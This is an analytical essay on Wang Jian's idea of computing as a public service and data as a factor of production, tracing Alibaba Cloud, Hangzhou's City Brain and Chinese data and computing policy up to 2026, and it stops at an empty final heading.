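# Wang Jian on computing as a public service and data as a factor of production

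## The three-part formula and its origin in cloud computing, 2008 to 2016

Wang Jian (王坚, born 1962) is a Chinese computer scientist who founded Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing business of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Cloud computing suppliers deliver computing over a network from shared data centres and charge for it by use. For more than a decade Wang has argued that the internet becomes infrastructure, data becomes a means of production and computing becomes a public service (互联网成为基础设施，数据成为生产资料，计算成为公共服务). "Means of production" is the Marxist term for the tools and materials that labour works with, and it raises the question of who owns them. Wang uses "public service" to mean computing that anyone can use over the network as they use electricity, whoever owns the supplier.

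Wang came to computing from psychology. He took his doctorate at Hangzhou University in 1990, headed its psychology department in the mid-1990s and joined Microsoft Research Asia in 1999. Alibaba hired him as chief architect in September 2008. He set up Alibaba Cloud a year later, ran it until 2013, and was the group's chief technology officer from 2012 to 2016. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 2019. In July 2023 he became director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute for AI and computing in Hangzhou with about 2,200 employees. Yicai Global reports that the Zhejiang provincial government sponsors the lab, with Zhejiang University as co-organiser, and announced his appointment, though some biographies place the lab under Alibaba. The formula therefore dates from Wang's years in a private company, although he has spoken since 2023 as the head of a public institution.

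### How a cloud works

Alibaba came to cloud computing through its online retail business. It holds an online sale every 11 November, called Double Eleven or Singles' Day. At the peak of the 2013 sale, more than 17 million people reached its website in one minute, according to Peking University's *The Fifth Alibaba Technology Forum launches big data competition* (2014). A retailer that buys enough servers for that minute pays for machines most of which sit idle for the rest of the year, so utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work over a period, stays low.

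A cloud gets round this by pooling. Software treats the servers in a data centre as one stock of processing, storage and communications, splits large jobs into pieces and sends the pieces to whichever servers are free. When a server fails, its programs and data move to another. Simson Garfinkel's *The Cloud Imperative* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) identifies virtualization as the advance that turned pooling into a business. Virtualization software provides only as much computing as a customer needs at a given moment and returns it to the pool afterwards. The supplier can measure what each customer uses and bill for it. Alibaba wrote its own pooling software, Apsara, with Wang as chief architect. The company's 2009 slogan, according to China Daily (2024), was "A data center is a single computer".

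Sorting is a fair test of that slogan because sorting a huge file forces the servers to exchange data constantly. In 2015 Alibaba's cloud sorted 100 terabytes in under seven minutes, compared with an earlier record of 23.4 minutes for the open-source system Apache Spark, according to the company's abstract for the QCon San Francisco talk *Technological Innovation at Alibaba*.

Armbrust and colleagues (2010) defined a cloud as the hardware and software of a data centre. A cloud is public if anyone can use it and pay as they go, and private if an organisation keeps it for itself. They called the service sold by a public cloud's owner "utility computing". Alibaba ran its November 2015 sale on public and private clouds together, as Tang Zinan, an Alibaba Cloud specialist, explained in a speech reported in Huanqiu's *阿里云资深专家汤子楠:双11背后的计算力量*. The company connected the private data centres of its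 two marketplaces, Taobao and Tmall, to its public cloud and moved part of the order and payment traffic there. At the peak, the system took 140,000 orders and 85,900 payments a second. After the sale, Alibaba returned the borrowed capacity to the common pool for other customers to use.

### The wording and its dates

The computing clause has the earliest firm date. In a January 2014 interview, Xconomy's *The New Internet Economy*, Wang said Alibaba had convinced itself that "computing as a utility" would power the internet economy. The interview also contains elements of the other clauses, but he had not yet connected them. He called Alibaba a data company, and he used the word "infrastructure" for the cloud, not the internet.

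The three ideas came together around the turn of 2016. Speaking to 1,500 students at Tsinghua University after the 2015 sale, Wang presented the internet as infrastructure, data as a massive new resource and computing as a universal service, according to Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *Wang Jian's Alibaba Technology Forum Talk*. On 17 January 2016 he spoke in Beijing at the annual meeting of the Future Forum, a gathering of scientists and business people. He described data there as a production material, according to Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *Wang Jian's 2016 Future Forum Speech*. Both accounts are condensed summaries, so they are good evidence for his ideas but not for his exact words.

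His book 在线 ("online") followed in 2016, and an English edition, *Being Online*, in October 2021. The copyright line on Audible gives both years. The whole formula appears in the headings of the English edition's eighth chapter, which Barnes & Noble lists. They describe the internet as "infrastructure and a platform for innovation", data as "a means of production and a type of natural resource", and computing as "a public utility".

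The translator chose that last phrase but didn't use it consistently, since a heading in the fourth chapter has "public service" instead. The difference matters in English because a public utility is a supplier of an essential service, public or private, with duties such as serving all customers at regulated prices. The Chinese 公共服务 literally means "public service", and Wang's argument doesn't depend on such duties.

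### What each clause claims

In the first clause, Wang treats the internet as something every industry depends on rather than as an industry itself. At the Future Forum he compared it to fire, saying that people who see the internet only as a convenience are like early humans, who could not have guessed what cooked food would do for them. He also likened it to a road between villages and a ship between continents, and ranked it above electricity because communication, commerce and education all depend on it. The 2014 interview includes a more modest example that is easier to check. Changba, a Chinese start-up with a mobile karaoke app, reached about 30 million users in roughly a year while running on the cloud. Its founders could rent computing capacity and reach users who were already online.

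Wang compared data to Columbus's arrival in the Americas, which brought sudden knowledge of a new world that people would spend years exploring. The comparison rests on a distinction between data and information. Wang told Xconomy that information is second-hand because somebody else has already digested it. Raw data leaves the next user free to find what its collector never looked for. He based a business plan on this distinction. He thought the people who use data are smarter than the company that holds it, so the company should provide a platform for them. He also held that data, like money, gains value by changing hands, and that using it only to tune an existing business was not enough.

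He traced the plan to a strategy meeting in 2008. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, gave the same date when he spoke beside Wang at Peking University in March 2014. Ma recalled that nobody had known whether sharing data could make money. Peking University reported that Alibaba opened a competition at the event, in which student teams would write recommendation algorithms using real records of customers' behaviour.

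The comparisons do not fully fit those records. A natural resource exists before anyone claims it, as did the new continent, although people already lived there, but shopping records come from shoppers. Data must belong to somebody before a company can exchange it like money, and Wang did not tell his interviewer who that was. Asked about privacy, he said that people give it up for convenience, as they do when they move from a village to an apartment. He said that Alibaba had to protect its customers' privacy, but that the value it brought them was even more important. *BOOK REVIEW*, a mixed review of the book in the Philippine newspaper Malaya, found in it the belief that whoever controls the data controls the future, and asked who would be left behind. Chinese policy later settled on a different term, factor of production (生产要素), meaning an input that earns a share of income, which Wang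 (2021) also used.

Computing has two comparisons, and they do different work. The steam engine, from the Future Forum talk, is about power: computing carries people past the limits of muscle and brain and extracts value from data. But a steam engine stood in the factory that owned it. Electricity brings in the network and the meter, and only electricity supports the claim about public service. Wang's argument in 2014 went by way of Walmart. Manufacturing on the scale that Walmart relied on needed electricity as a utility, so without that utility there would have been no Walmart, and an economy of internet companies would need computing in the same way. He therefore named electricity, and not Amazon, as Alibaba Cloud's competitor, and he had considered calling the company General Computing, after General Motors. Inside Alibaba, which then had some 25 business units, he was pushing for one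 shared supply of computing without what he called different plugs and voltages. (In 2023 he added AI models to the comparison, as the electric motors that would use most of the current, according to China Electronics News (2024).)

Each part of the formula depends on the other two. Data needs the internet because data that sits offline might as well not exist, as a reader of the book put it in Alibaba Cloud's *Dr. Jian Wang's Perspectives from Being Online*. It also needs computing, or nobody can get anything out of it. Customers reach the computing over the internet, and what they do there produces more data. On Double Eleven, all of this happened in a day. Shoppers arrived over the network, their orders became data, and the cloud had to keep up with them.

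### What "public service" leaves out

Wang promises easy access and payment by use. This does not require state ownership of the supplier, free computing or regulated prices, and Alibaba Cloud was a company selling a product. One of the book's headings is "There Is No Public or Private Cloud, Only the Utility Cloud", which is at odds with the standard definitions but makes sense if payment by use is the test. An organisation that builds a private cloud bears its full cost, as Garfinkel pointed out, and loses the main benefit, utility pricing, so on Wang's terms it has bought computers rather than joined a service.

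Ordinary Chinese usage is close to Wang's. The textbook chapter *热点技术在计算机网络中的应用* ("Applications of hot technologies in computer networks") likens the cloud to water and electricity because customers can draw on it at any time and pay for what they use. The English word "utility" has further connotations, and Errata Security (2011), an American computer security blog, objected to it because of them. It argued that utilities attract regulation, control and monitoring, and that the cloud should stay a commodity. Even if that fear is misplaced, the objection exposes a gap in Wang's comparison. In many countries electricity reached poor and remote households partly because governments obliged or paid suppliers to connect them. Wang adopted on-demand access and payment by use but left out the obligation to connect people, so the word "service" in his "public service" is much better founded than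 the word "public".

Maria Lindh makes a more general criticism in a historical review of business writing, arguing that people have repeatedly used the utility metaphor to play down the stakes of new information technology by making it look neutral and politically unobtrusive. Wang's second clause strengthens her case, because if data is a means of production, a cloud company holds its customers' raw materials, which a power company does not do.

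### The computing utility before Wang

Official biographies credit Wang with the idea. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Keynote Speech Speaker* (2025) calls him "the first to propose the industry model of computing as a public service". Porchlight Books' *Jian Wang* makes the weaker claim that he took the lead in proposing it. Both wordings may well be translations of the same Chinese phrase.

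If the claim is about the idea, it is wrong by about half a century. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said at the centennial of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1961 that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Each subscriber would pay only for the capacity used and would have access to the programming languages of a very large system. Some subscribers might sell services to others, and a new industry might grow from this. His description covers most of the modern public cloud except the internet. *Information Superbahn* (2023), a paper in a Chinese computer science journal, credits McCarthy with the idea and adds that sixty years of progress have not fully realised his vision.

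Others besides McCarthy saw computing as a utility. Jack Dennis belonged to the study group on MIT's future computers that McCarthy led in 1960. In *Toward the Computer Utility*, he recalls that his colleague Robert Fano pictured the computer utility as a repository of a community's knowledge, with data and procedures that its members could readily share, so the link between shared computing and shared data is also old. *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, by David and Fano, compares computing to cars, electric power and telephones, and notes that those technologies brought harm as well as benefits. In 1966 the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published a book on the subject, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*.

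The claim does not hold even with the words "industry model". The American writer Nicholas Carr argued in a management journal in 2005 that computing would become a utility. He recalls on his blog Rough Type that many big computer companies found the notion laughable at the time. His 2008 book, *The Big Switch*, compared the cloud with the early electricity industry, and in a speech covered by Datamation (2009) he predicted that new services and markets would grow on the cloud as they had on the grid. By then, Amazon had been renting out metered computing for about three years. In China, Xu and Li (2012), in *A Dozen Essential Issues of Computing for the Masses*, proposed low-cost computing for the whole population as the field's task for the next thirty years. They published twenty months before Wang's interview in Seattle but nearly three years after he had set up Alibaba Cloud, so the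 dates do not show who influenced whom.

Wang's own contribution lies in the combination. Garfinkel based his 2011 case for the cloud on an office budget. A mail server for fifty employees cost at least $3,250 to set up and cloud mail cost $6,000 a year, but he still favored the cloud because running a server also took staff, security updates and air conditioning. Wang argued at the scale of an economy. He treated data as an input to production, where Fano had treated shared data as a community's knowledge, and he thought cheap computing mattered because there was so much new data to process. "The scale of computing will become the competitiveness of a country," he said at Peking University in 2014, and he went on to say the same of a company, a school and an individual. He used the vocabulary of Chinese political economy and could point to a working system. He may also have been the first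 in China to build a business on the idea. That claim is narrower and more plausible than the official one, but the biographies offer neither a date nor a document for it.

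## Data as a factor of production in Chinese policy, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, launched City Brain, which applied Wang's idea of data as a factor of production to road traffic. The system gathers data from cameras and vehicles and uses it to set traffic lights. Wang argued for it by pointing out that the camera and the traffic light at a junction hung on the same pole, but nobody had connected them, so the light could not respond to what the camera recorded. Wang (2017) called this the farthest distance in the world. One city's traffic cameras recorded more video in a day than a person could watch in 100 years, and cities deleted most of it or stored it unused.

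### Hangzhou City Brain

Caprotti and Liu (2020), in *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, trace the project to April 2016, when the city government asked for help with congestion. Thirteen technology companies and up to 11 municipal departments took part, according to Shine's *Brainpower to tackle city traffic headache*. Software running on Apsara, Alibaba's cloud system, counted the cars at each junction and recorded whether they went straight, left or right. It combined these counts with the positions of cars and buses and with data from telecom operators and internet companies. It compared current traffic with past patterns and forecasts, then worked out how long each light should stay green. It could also rearrange lanes, ban a turn, or time the lights along an ambulance's route. By 2018 it covered 1,300 traffic lights, about a quarter of the crossroads in three districts,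 and sent some 200 traffic officers to incidents by smartphone alert, without a human dispatcher.

Most of the published results for City Brain come from people who built or ran it. Shine reported that in the first trial, in Xiaoshan district, traffic speeds rose by about 3% on average and 11% at best. The launch report on Huanqiu gave only the 11% figure. A year later Wang wrote that City Brain had cut passage time at 128 junctions by 15.3%. Caprotti and Liu, citing Alibaba Cloud, give 15.3% as the increase in speed, which would cut travel time by only 13.3%. According to China Services Info, police in Xiaoshan, whose deputy chief directed the tests there, said that emergency vehicles saved an average of seven minutes per mission.

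The most widely reported result is Hangzhou's drop in TomTom's congestion ranking. The Dutch mapping company placed the city fifth among China's most congested in 2015, and CNN (2019) reported that it had fallen to 57th and that Alibaba credited City Brain. But a city's rank also changes when traffic gets worse elsewhere or when it opens a new metro line, and City Brain controlled only a minority of Hangzhou's lights. Isolating its effect would require a comparison with similar junctions outside the system. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, a later academic case study by Guo and Leong, reports an average improvement in traffic efficiency only for the pilot corridors, along with much shorter emergency response times. These are respectable results for a traffic system, but they fall far short of Wang's 2016 goal that Hangzhou would not need traditional traffic control by 2022.

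City Brain's cameras were used for policing as well as for controlling traffic lights. The system learned to recognise 12 kinds of incident, including jaywalking and hit-and-runs, and identified offenders by number plate and increasingly by appearance. Wang's own article mentions 500 automatic alarms a day for criminal activity in the city centre, with 92% accuracy. If that means 92% of alarms were correct, about 40 a day were false. A taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that if a camera caught someone walking around the car at the wrong moment, the system classed the driver as rude to a passenger, and the penalty was three licence points and 100 yuan. Shen's *Alibaba’s cloud system helps Chinese police watch the roads with surveillance cameras*, written for a news site that Alibaba then owned, reports that Hangzhou's police also used facial recognition with the platform. The Week's *How Alibaba’s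 City Brain is solving traffic congestion* reports privacy campaigners' warnings that other cities could use the system for surveillance.

In response, Wang told CNN, "We have to solve the privacy issue". He argued that the benefits would outweigh the concerns, mainly because cities could run on fewer natural resources. His argument weighs a benefit to everyone against a risk to particular people, and it sets no limit on how the police may use the footage. Such limits are possible. When Kuala Lumpur adopted City Brain in 2018, the Malaysian authorities asked for a version that covered only traffic, urban planning and the environment.

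### Who owns data and who earns from it

Wang predicted that data would matter more than land to the development of cities. Land has an owner and earns rent, but it is not obvious who owns the data in City Brain or whether it earns rent. Drivers produced the data, public cameras recorded it, and Alibaba's software made it useful. Seven employees of Hangzhou's transport department helped design City Brain. By the end of 2018, Alibaba had taken it to 15 other Chinese cities and Kuala Lumpur. One of Caprotti and Liu's interviewees said that what Alibaba did beyond Hangzhou, and how many deals it won, was up to Alibaba.

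"Means of production" and "factor of production" raise different questions about this arrangement. In Marxist theory, whoever owns the means of production controls the work and keeps what remains after paying the workers, so calling data a means of production makes it important whether the footage belongs to the police, the company, the drivers or the public. A factor of production earns income, as labour earns wages. Calling data a factor therefore shifts the question to how much of the income from a traffic forecast is due to the data, and who should receive it. A government can decide who gets paid without deciding who owns the footage, for instance by letting a company sell forecasts and taking a percentage for the city, and Chinese policy has mostly taken this approach.

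Data is an unusual factor of production because it is nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much of it for others. Any number of firms can use the same traffic records, but two firms cannot drive the same lorry to different places at the same time. The American economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti based their paper *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) on this property.

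Suppose a set of traffic records costs 1 million yuan to collect and saves each delivery firm that uses it 2 million yuan. With one user, the net gain is 1 million yuan. With ten users, it is 19 million, because the savings rise to 20 million while the collection cost stays the same. All ten firms can use the same records, but if each needed a lorry, they would have to buy ten.

Suppose the first firm has an exclusive right to the records and would lose 5 million yuan of business if its nine rivals had them too. The rivals would save 18 million between them, so they could pay the owner more than 5 million for access and everyone would be better off. In practice the sale may fail, leaving the records with the owner alone. The owner may fear losing the whole business, or that a buyer will pass on copies, and buyers cannot easily judge the records before using them. But if the exclusive right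 were abolished and the firm expected its rivals to get the records free, it would not collect them, because it would spend 1 million and lose 5 million of business to save 2 million.

Jones and Tonetti argue that firms that own data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. In their model, consumer ownership comes close to the best outcome because consumers can sell the same data to many firms and withhold what they want to keep private. This depends on consumers having a real choice about the sale, which drivers filmed by police cameras don't have. Nonrivalry makes data worth sharing, but it also makes data hard to confine to one purpose, a drawback the delivery example leaves out. Footage used to set a traffic light, for example, remains available to the police.

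### From speeches to property rights, 2016 to 2022

Chinese leaders were already describing digital information as a factor of production when City Brain opened. The Communist Party had made big data a national strategy in 2015. In September 2016 the G20 summit in Hangzhou adopted a definition of the digital economy that treats digitised knowledge and information as the key factor of production, as the computer scientist Mei Hong recalls in an essay on big data.

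In 2017 speeches, two Chinese leaders called data itself a key factor. Wang Huning, newly promoted to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top ruling body, spoke at the World Internet Conference that December. He called for treating data as "a key factor of production" and letting it flow more openly, according to DigiChina's translation, *Wang Huning’s Speech at the 4th World Internet Conference in Wuzhen* (2017). Xi Jinping recalled in 2021 that he had also urged the Politburo in 2017 to build a digital economy with data as its key factor. Both men were talking about growth, and neither statement dealt with payment.

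In October 2019, the Fourth Plenum of the Party's Central Committee added data to labour, capital, land, knowledge, technology and management as factors of production whose contribution the market would judge and reward. In April 2020, the central authorities published opinions on factor markets, with a separate heading for data beside those for land, labour, capital and technology. They told governments to open up public data and called for work on property rights suited to data. Official accounts date the change to either 2019 or 2020 because data became eligible for a share of income in the first year and became a traded factor with its own policy in the second.

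Wang responded in 2021 with a one-page article in Science and Technology Review, a Chinese journal. He signed it as chairman of Alibaba's technology committee, and it also identified him as chief scientist of the China Academy of Industrial Internet. Its subject was industrial data, which comes largely from machines and raises fewer questions of privacy than shopping records or street cameras. Wang (2021) complained that such data was isolated, scattered and closed, and made five proposals:

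- The government should plan for open sharing, with common standards, a pricing mechanism and possibly a national exchange for industrial data.
- Legislators should explore rules on who owns data, and regulators should admit only qualified traders. The division of income should align the incentives of government, firms and individuals.
- Engineers should develop software under Chinese control, and use blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter) to establish rights and responsibilities in data trading.
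- Companies should run pilot projects and then join them up.
- China should negotiate rules for cross-border data with its partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad.

In 2014 Wang compared data to money without saying who owned it. In the second proposal he wanted the law to decide, but he did not propose an owner or a formula for dividing the income. The fifth proposal is in some tension with the first, because it includes strengthening Chinese control over industrial data from cooperation zones abroad. Open sharing at home and control abroad may both serve Chinese industry, but a partner country could fairly ask for the same control over its own data.

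Lawmakers found it hard to decide who owns data. Zhang Jihong, a law professor who had helped draft Shanghai's data regulation, gave the example in Wenhui Daily (2023) of a diner who photographs a dish and posts the picture with a review on the restaurant site Dianping. It was unclear whether the data belonged to the diner or the site, and whether copyright law, competition law or the civil code applied. Shanghai's regulation of November 2021 protected property interests that arise from processing data but did not settle who owned the underlying data.

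In December 2022 the central authorities did much the same for the whole country in a policy document known as the "Data Twenty Measures". It sets out separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market data products. On a plausible reading, the restaurant site could hold the reviews, an analytics firm could process them under licence, and a third company could sell the resulting guide to popular districts, and none of them would have to own the reviews. According to Zhang, the measures put the ownership dispute aside to promote the economic value of data.

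Splitting the rights suits a nonrival good because the holder can license the same data to many processors. But a holder who fears competition can still refuse. Splitting the rights also does not guarantee the diner anything. Zhang mentioned the future possibility of data trusts, in which people would entrust their data to a professional body and receive money or discounts in return. Another speaker on the panel, Lin Zhenyang, imagined a future "data bank" that would split revenue equally between the public treasury and the individual.

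### Did Wang influence the policy?

Wang's formula dates from around the start of 2016, nearly four years before the Fourth Plenum, and he presented it to official audiences. At the opening of the 2016 big data expo in Guiyang, he named the internet, computing and data as the three cornerstones of new technology, according to Huanqiu's *阿里云:2016数博会,我们可不仅是在参展!* (2016). Some policymakers may well have known his argument.

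Familiarity with Wang's argument does not show that policymakers acted on it. The big data strategy of 2015 and the G20 definition of 2016 show that similar ideas were circulating in separate official channels. The leaders also chose the word "factor" over Wang's "means". Wang credited the Fourth Plenum with first proposing that data should share in the distribution of income, and his 2021 article uses the Party's vocabulary, so by then policy was at least influencing him. Showing that he also influenced policy would require a drafting record or an official's account of having consulted him.

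The case that Wang's work changed government institutions is much stronger in Hangzhou. The city set up a Bureau of Data Resource in 2017 to standardise its use of data and get more out of platforms such as Wang's City Brain. The central government created a comparable body six years later. Caprotti and Liu conclude that City Brain required changes of this kind in the city government.

### Building a data market, 2023 to 2026

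The comparable body is the National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 to set basic rules for data and coordinate its sharing and use. China already had dozens of data exchanges by then, and they had run into the difficulties described in the delivery example. Du Le, whose company in Wuhan began as an exchange in 2015, told the Wenhui Daily panel that buyers could not tell whether data was lawful or any good until they used it. Du also found that 95% of customers wanted a service based on data rather than the data itself. The company switched to selling services in 2018.

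Since January 2024, accounting rules from the Ministry of Finance have allowed companies to enter qualifying data on their balance sheets as an intangible asset, or as inventory if they hold it for sale. This gives a company a reason to find out what data it has. But companies first record the data at what they spent on it, which in the delivery example would be 1 million yuan whether one firm used the records or ten.

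The national data infrastructure guidelines, which three ministries and agencies released in January 2025, deal more directly with wide use. They provide for trials until 2026, construction in 2027 and 2028, and a basic national structure by 2029. Common identifiers, identity checks and interfaces would let one organisation find and reuse data that another holds. The guidelines aim for a "public service system" for circulating data, in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), so officials here apply to data the phrase that Wang applied to computing. CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) describes the plan as an attempt to make most of China's public data, data that companies disclose and personal data usable through one catalogue, and notes that the guidelines do not name the ministries that would carry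 this out. The design includes privacy rules and techniques for computing on data without revealing it, but a single catalogue that includes personal data would still raise the City Brain problem on a national scale.

In July 2026 the National Data Administration issued trial rules for registering data property rights. According to Xinhua, a registry checks the description of the data, its source and the rights claimed, publishes the claim so that others can object, and then issues a certificate. Public institutions and companies can act as registries if they qualify for a national list. Experts quoted by Xinhua saw the rules as the step that turns the Data Twenty Measures into working rules. A certificate should make licensing cheaper, because a buyer can see who has the right to sell. It could also help a holder keep others out, and which effect is larger will depend on how often holders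 choose to license.

In 2025, the number of companies' data products and services rose by 29.29% and the value of transactions in them by 39.8%, according to official results in Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026), which gives no total in yuan. Chen (2026), in *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom*, puts the whole data industry at 6.78 trillion yuan, about 1 trillion dollars. Nearly three-quarters of that came from software and data resource products, categories that include AI applications and metered access to AI models, so the figure is a poor measure of what the suppliers of data earned. China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in the year (a zettabyte is about a trillion gigabytes), and officials counted 1.67 zettabytes as active, equal to about 3% of the year's output. This suggests that Wang's complaint about unwatched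 video still applies.

The state then entered the data business itself. On 20 October 2026 it inaugurated China National Data Group, the hundredth company that the central government administers directly. The group will offer data services and supply datasets for AI, according to Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026). Because a state company can now hold and process data on a large scale, the group revives the older question of who should own the means of production. A public owner could widely license data that a private owner would keep to itself, but without a duty to supply others on equal terms, it could also withhold more data than anyone else.

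On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI for public comment. According to Xinhua, the draft's twelve measures would extend the property rights system to data that companies use to train and run AI models, clarify liability when data changes hands, and "support and encourage" paying for data, which is weaker than requiring it. Payments to the registered holder of a dataset would not necessarily reach the people whose reviews, journeys or purchases it records.

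## Computing as a public service in practice, 2020 to 2026

A dataset earns nothing until someone computes with it, so China's data market depends on the last part of Wang's formula, computing as a public service. In March 2024 Wang told China Electronics News that most of the country's computing did not yet work that way, estimating that only 20% to 30% of China's servers supplied a real cloud service. He argued that the cloud did the most good as a public service and that selling servers did not amount to providing one. OpenAI, for example, needed a cloud service from Microsoft rather than circuit boards.

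### Motors, tokens and infrastructure

Wang divided the history of the cloud into three waves. In the first, about ten years earlier, start-ups such as the Chinese games company miHoYo built their whole business on the cloud, but the Chinese market matured too slowly. In the second, established companies adopted it, but not in a way that moved the Chinese industry in the right direction. By the end of 2023, Alibaba had 4% of the world market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 66%. The third wave was generative AI, in which China would either catch up or fall further behind.

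At Alibaba's 2023 conference, Wang compared AI models with electric motors, which explains why he expected so much of AI. Motors give people a reason to buy far more electricity than lamps do, and he expected new kinds of business to grow up around models. In 2024, he said that training used the most computing at first, but that everyday use might overtake it, and that China would then have an industry.

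Use has certainly grown. Chinese models were handling more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, over 1,000 times the level of early 2024, according to official figures in China Securities Journal's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026). (A token is the unit, often a word or part of one, into which a model breaks its input and output.)

In September 2024 Wang extended the argument to data and models in a speech in Shanghai, translated in Geopolitechs' *Founder of Alibaba Cloud on AI, AI+ and AI Infrastructure* (2024). His example was a famous image-recognition paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two students, which combined an organised collection of images, a known type of neural network and two graphics cards of the kind found in every Chinese internet café. None of the three was new, but together they set the pattern for the field. Each had since grown more than a thousandfold, and Wang said that data,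 algorithms and computing power would have no value outside an infrastructure. That claim is too strong, since Hinton's students used only two graphics cards, but it is more plausible for models that need thousands of chips.

Wang also valued the token as a unit of sale, because an industry struggles without a clear way to price its services. The token serves AI roughly as the kilowatt-hour serves electricity, but a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy, while a token from a large model usually takes much more computing than one from a small model. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that his company instead sells computing by the "degree", the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. One degree is 312 trillion calculations a second for an hour, and costs 18 yuan. This unit measures computing more directly than a token does, but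 so far it is only one company's unit.

### What utilisation is worth

The economic case for a shared cloud depends on utilisation. A job that would keep 100 servers fully busy needs 250 servers at 40% utilisation and 2,000 at 5%.

Those two rates come from Deloitte's *公共云优先打造智能时代的开放创新基础设施* (2024), whose title begins "Public cloud first". The report quotes Wang's formula, promotes Alibaba's products throughout and takes some of its market data from an Alibaba website, so it is best read as an interested party's case. It compares private clouds to the adapters that let people plug toasters into lamp sockets until houses had proper outlets.

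Its main calculation concerns national capacity. In 2021 the United States had 34% of the world's computing capacity and China 33%, but public clouds supplied 65% of the American capacity and only 28% of the Chinese. After adjusting for utilisation, Deloitte puts the two countries' "actual" shares at 9.54% and 5.12%. The obvious way to get there is to weight each part by its rate:

- United States: 34% × (65% × 40% + 35% × 5%) = 9.4%
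- China: 33% × (28% × 40% + 72% × 5%) = 4.9%

Neither matches the published totals. A private rate of about 6% comes very close to both, but the report gives 5% as the ceiling. Its summary prints the totals next to the 2023 capacity shares of 43% and 26%. Using those shares would give 11.9% and 3.8%, a much wider gap. The results estimate how much of the world's installed capacity was doing useful work in each country, so they are not shares in the usual sense.

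The 5% figure is the bigger weakness, because the newspaper article cited for it gives 5% to 10% for servers in many Chinese data centres and doesn't single out private clouds. At 10%, the public cloud's advantage falls from eightfold to fourfold. The rates also describe ordinary processors, whereas AI runs mostly on graphics chips.

The evidence for AI is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Xia Lixue, head of Infinigence, which sells software for pooling different makes of chip, told China Securities Journal that China's AI computing centres average less than 60% utilisation. Fang said that few customers apart from model developers get above 20% utilisation from their graphics chips in a single line of business. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Both men sell a remedy for the waste they describe. Pooling surely reduces the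 number of machines needed, but an eightfold reduction is not a safe assumption for planning.

### From eight hubs to one network

The Chinese government addressed the same problem by planning where computing happens. A 2021 plan named eight hub regions for data centres: four around the big eastern cities and Chengdu-Chongqing, and four in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The East Data West Compute project (东数西算), which followed in 2022, sends computing work that can wait from the crowded east to the west, where land and clean power are cheaper.

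Liu Shaowei, a research head at the equipment maker Huawei, explained the reasoning in Huanqiu's *IPv6+”智能云网,构建算力时代的联接底座* (2022). About 5% of data, such as that from self-driving cars, needs a response within 10 milliseconds. Another 15% can wait up to 30 milliseconds, and the other 80%, including backups and much AI training, can wait longer. Western data centres can run on 1.2 units of electricity for every unit their computers use, against an eastern average of 1.5, so the same work takes a fifth less power. Liu's long-term goal was "one computer for the whole country", whereas Alibaba's old slogan had described a single data centre as one computer. The goal also included computing as a public service, so by 2022 a rival supplier was using Wang's phrase.

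In October 2023 six ministries and agencies, led by the industry ministry (MIIT), set targets in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). They aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing by 2025 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). Like Wang, they wanted suppliers to pool capacity through cloud services. They also asked for stronger justification for new projects in places where less than half the rack space was occupied, evidently aware that local governments might build data centres that nobody used.

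Pooling computing capacity proved harder than building it. Chen Xiaohong and colleagues (2023), in *我国算力服务体系构建及路径研究*, found no common technical standards for computing services and no established channels for moving capacity to where people needed it. The national data infrastructure guidelines of January 2025 called for very fast optical links between the hubs. China Securities Journal reported that by March 2026 China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing alone, 2.5 times as much as a year earlier, and that signals between the hubs, or from any province to a hub, took no more than 20 milliseconds. By Liu's figures, that is fast enough for at least 80% of data.

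Yet the centres on this network run more than ten kinds of chip, with software and communication protocols that do not match, so a fast line between two centres is not enough to let a customer move a job from one to the other. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, added that moving data to distant chips has heavy costs. The computing network is now one of six infrastructure networks in the plan for 2026 to 2030, and the state planning commission said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building it. An electricity grid needs rules for dispatching power as well as physical lines. China has laid many of the lines for computing, but the equivalent rules are still at an early stage.

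### Vouchers in Hohhot

Local governments have directly subsidised access to computing. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million yuan in "computing vouchers" that reduce customers' bills and 20 million yuan in vouchers for AI models, according to Lian Peng's *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (2026).

At Fang's price of 18 yuan a degree, the 50 million yuan in vouchers would buy about 2.8 million degrees, or roughly the work of 317 chips of that speed running all year. Those chips would account for less than 0.1% of the capacity of Hohhot's data centres, which is 125,000 PFLOPS (a PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). If the vouchers covered half of each bill, they would support twice as much computing, but still less than 0.2% of capacity. The help may be real for a student or a small firm, but the budget is fixed and nobody is entitled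 to a share, so the vouchers work more like a grant scheme than a connection to the electricity grid.

Wang would probably not have started with vouchers, since he said in March 2023, as a delegate to China's national political advisory body, that a sound environment mattered more to small and medium-sized firms than funds (Chen, 2023, *Computing Power Is Digital Era Pillar, Alibaba Cloud Founder Says*). Hohhot has also tried to build a market, opening a trading zone for tokens in May 2026. Lian says it is still at an early stage, with unproven trading volumes, and lists utilisation and the transfer of work between regions among the city's weak points.

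### Which firms gained

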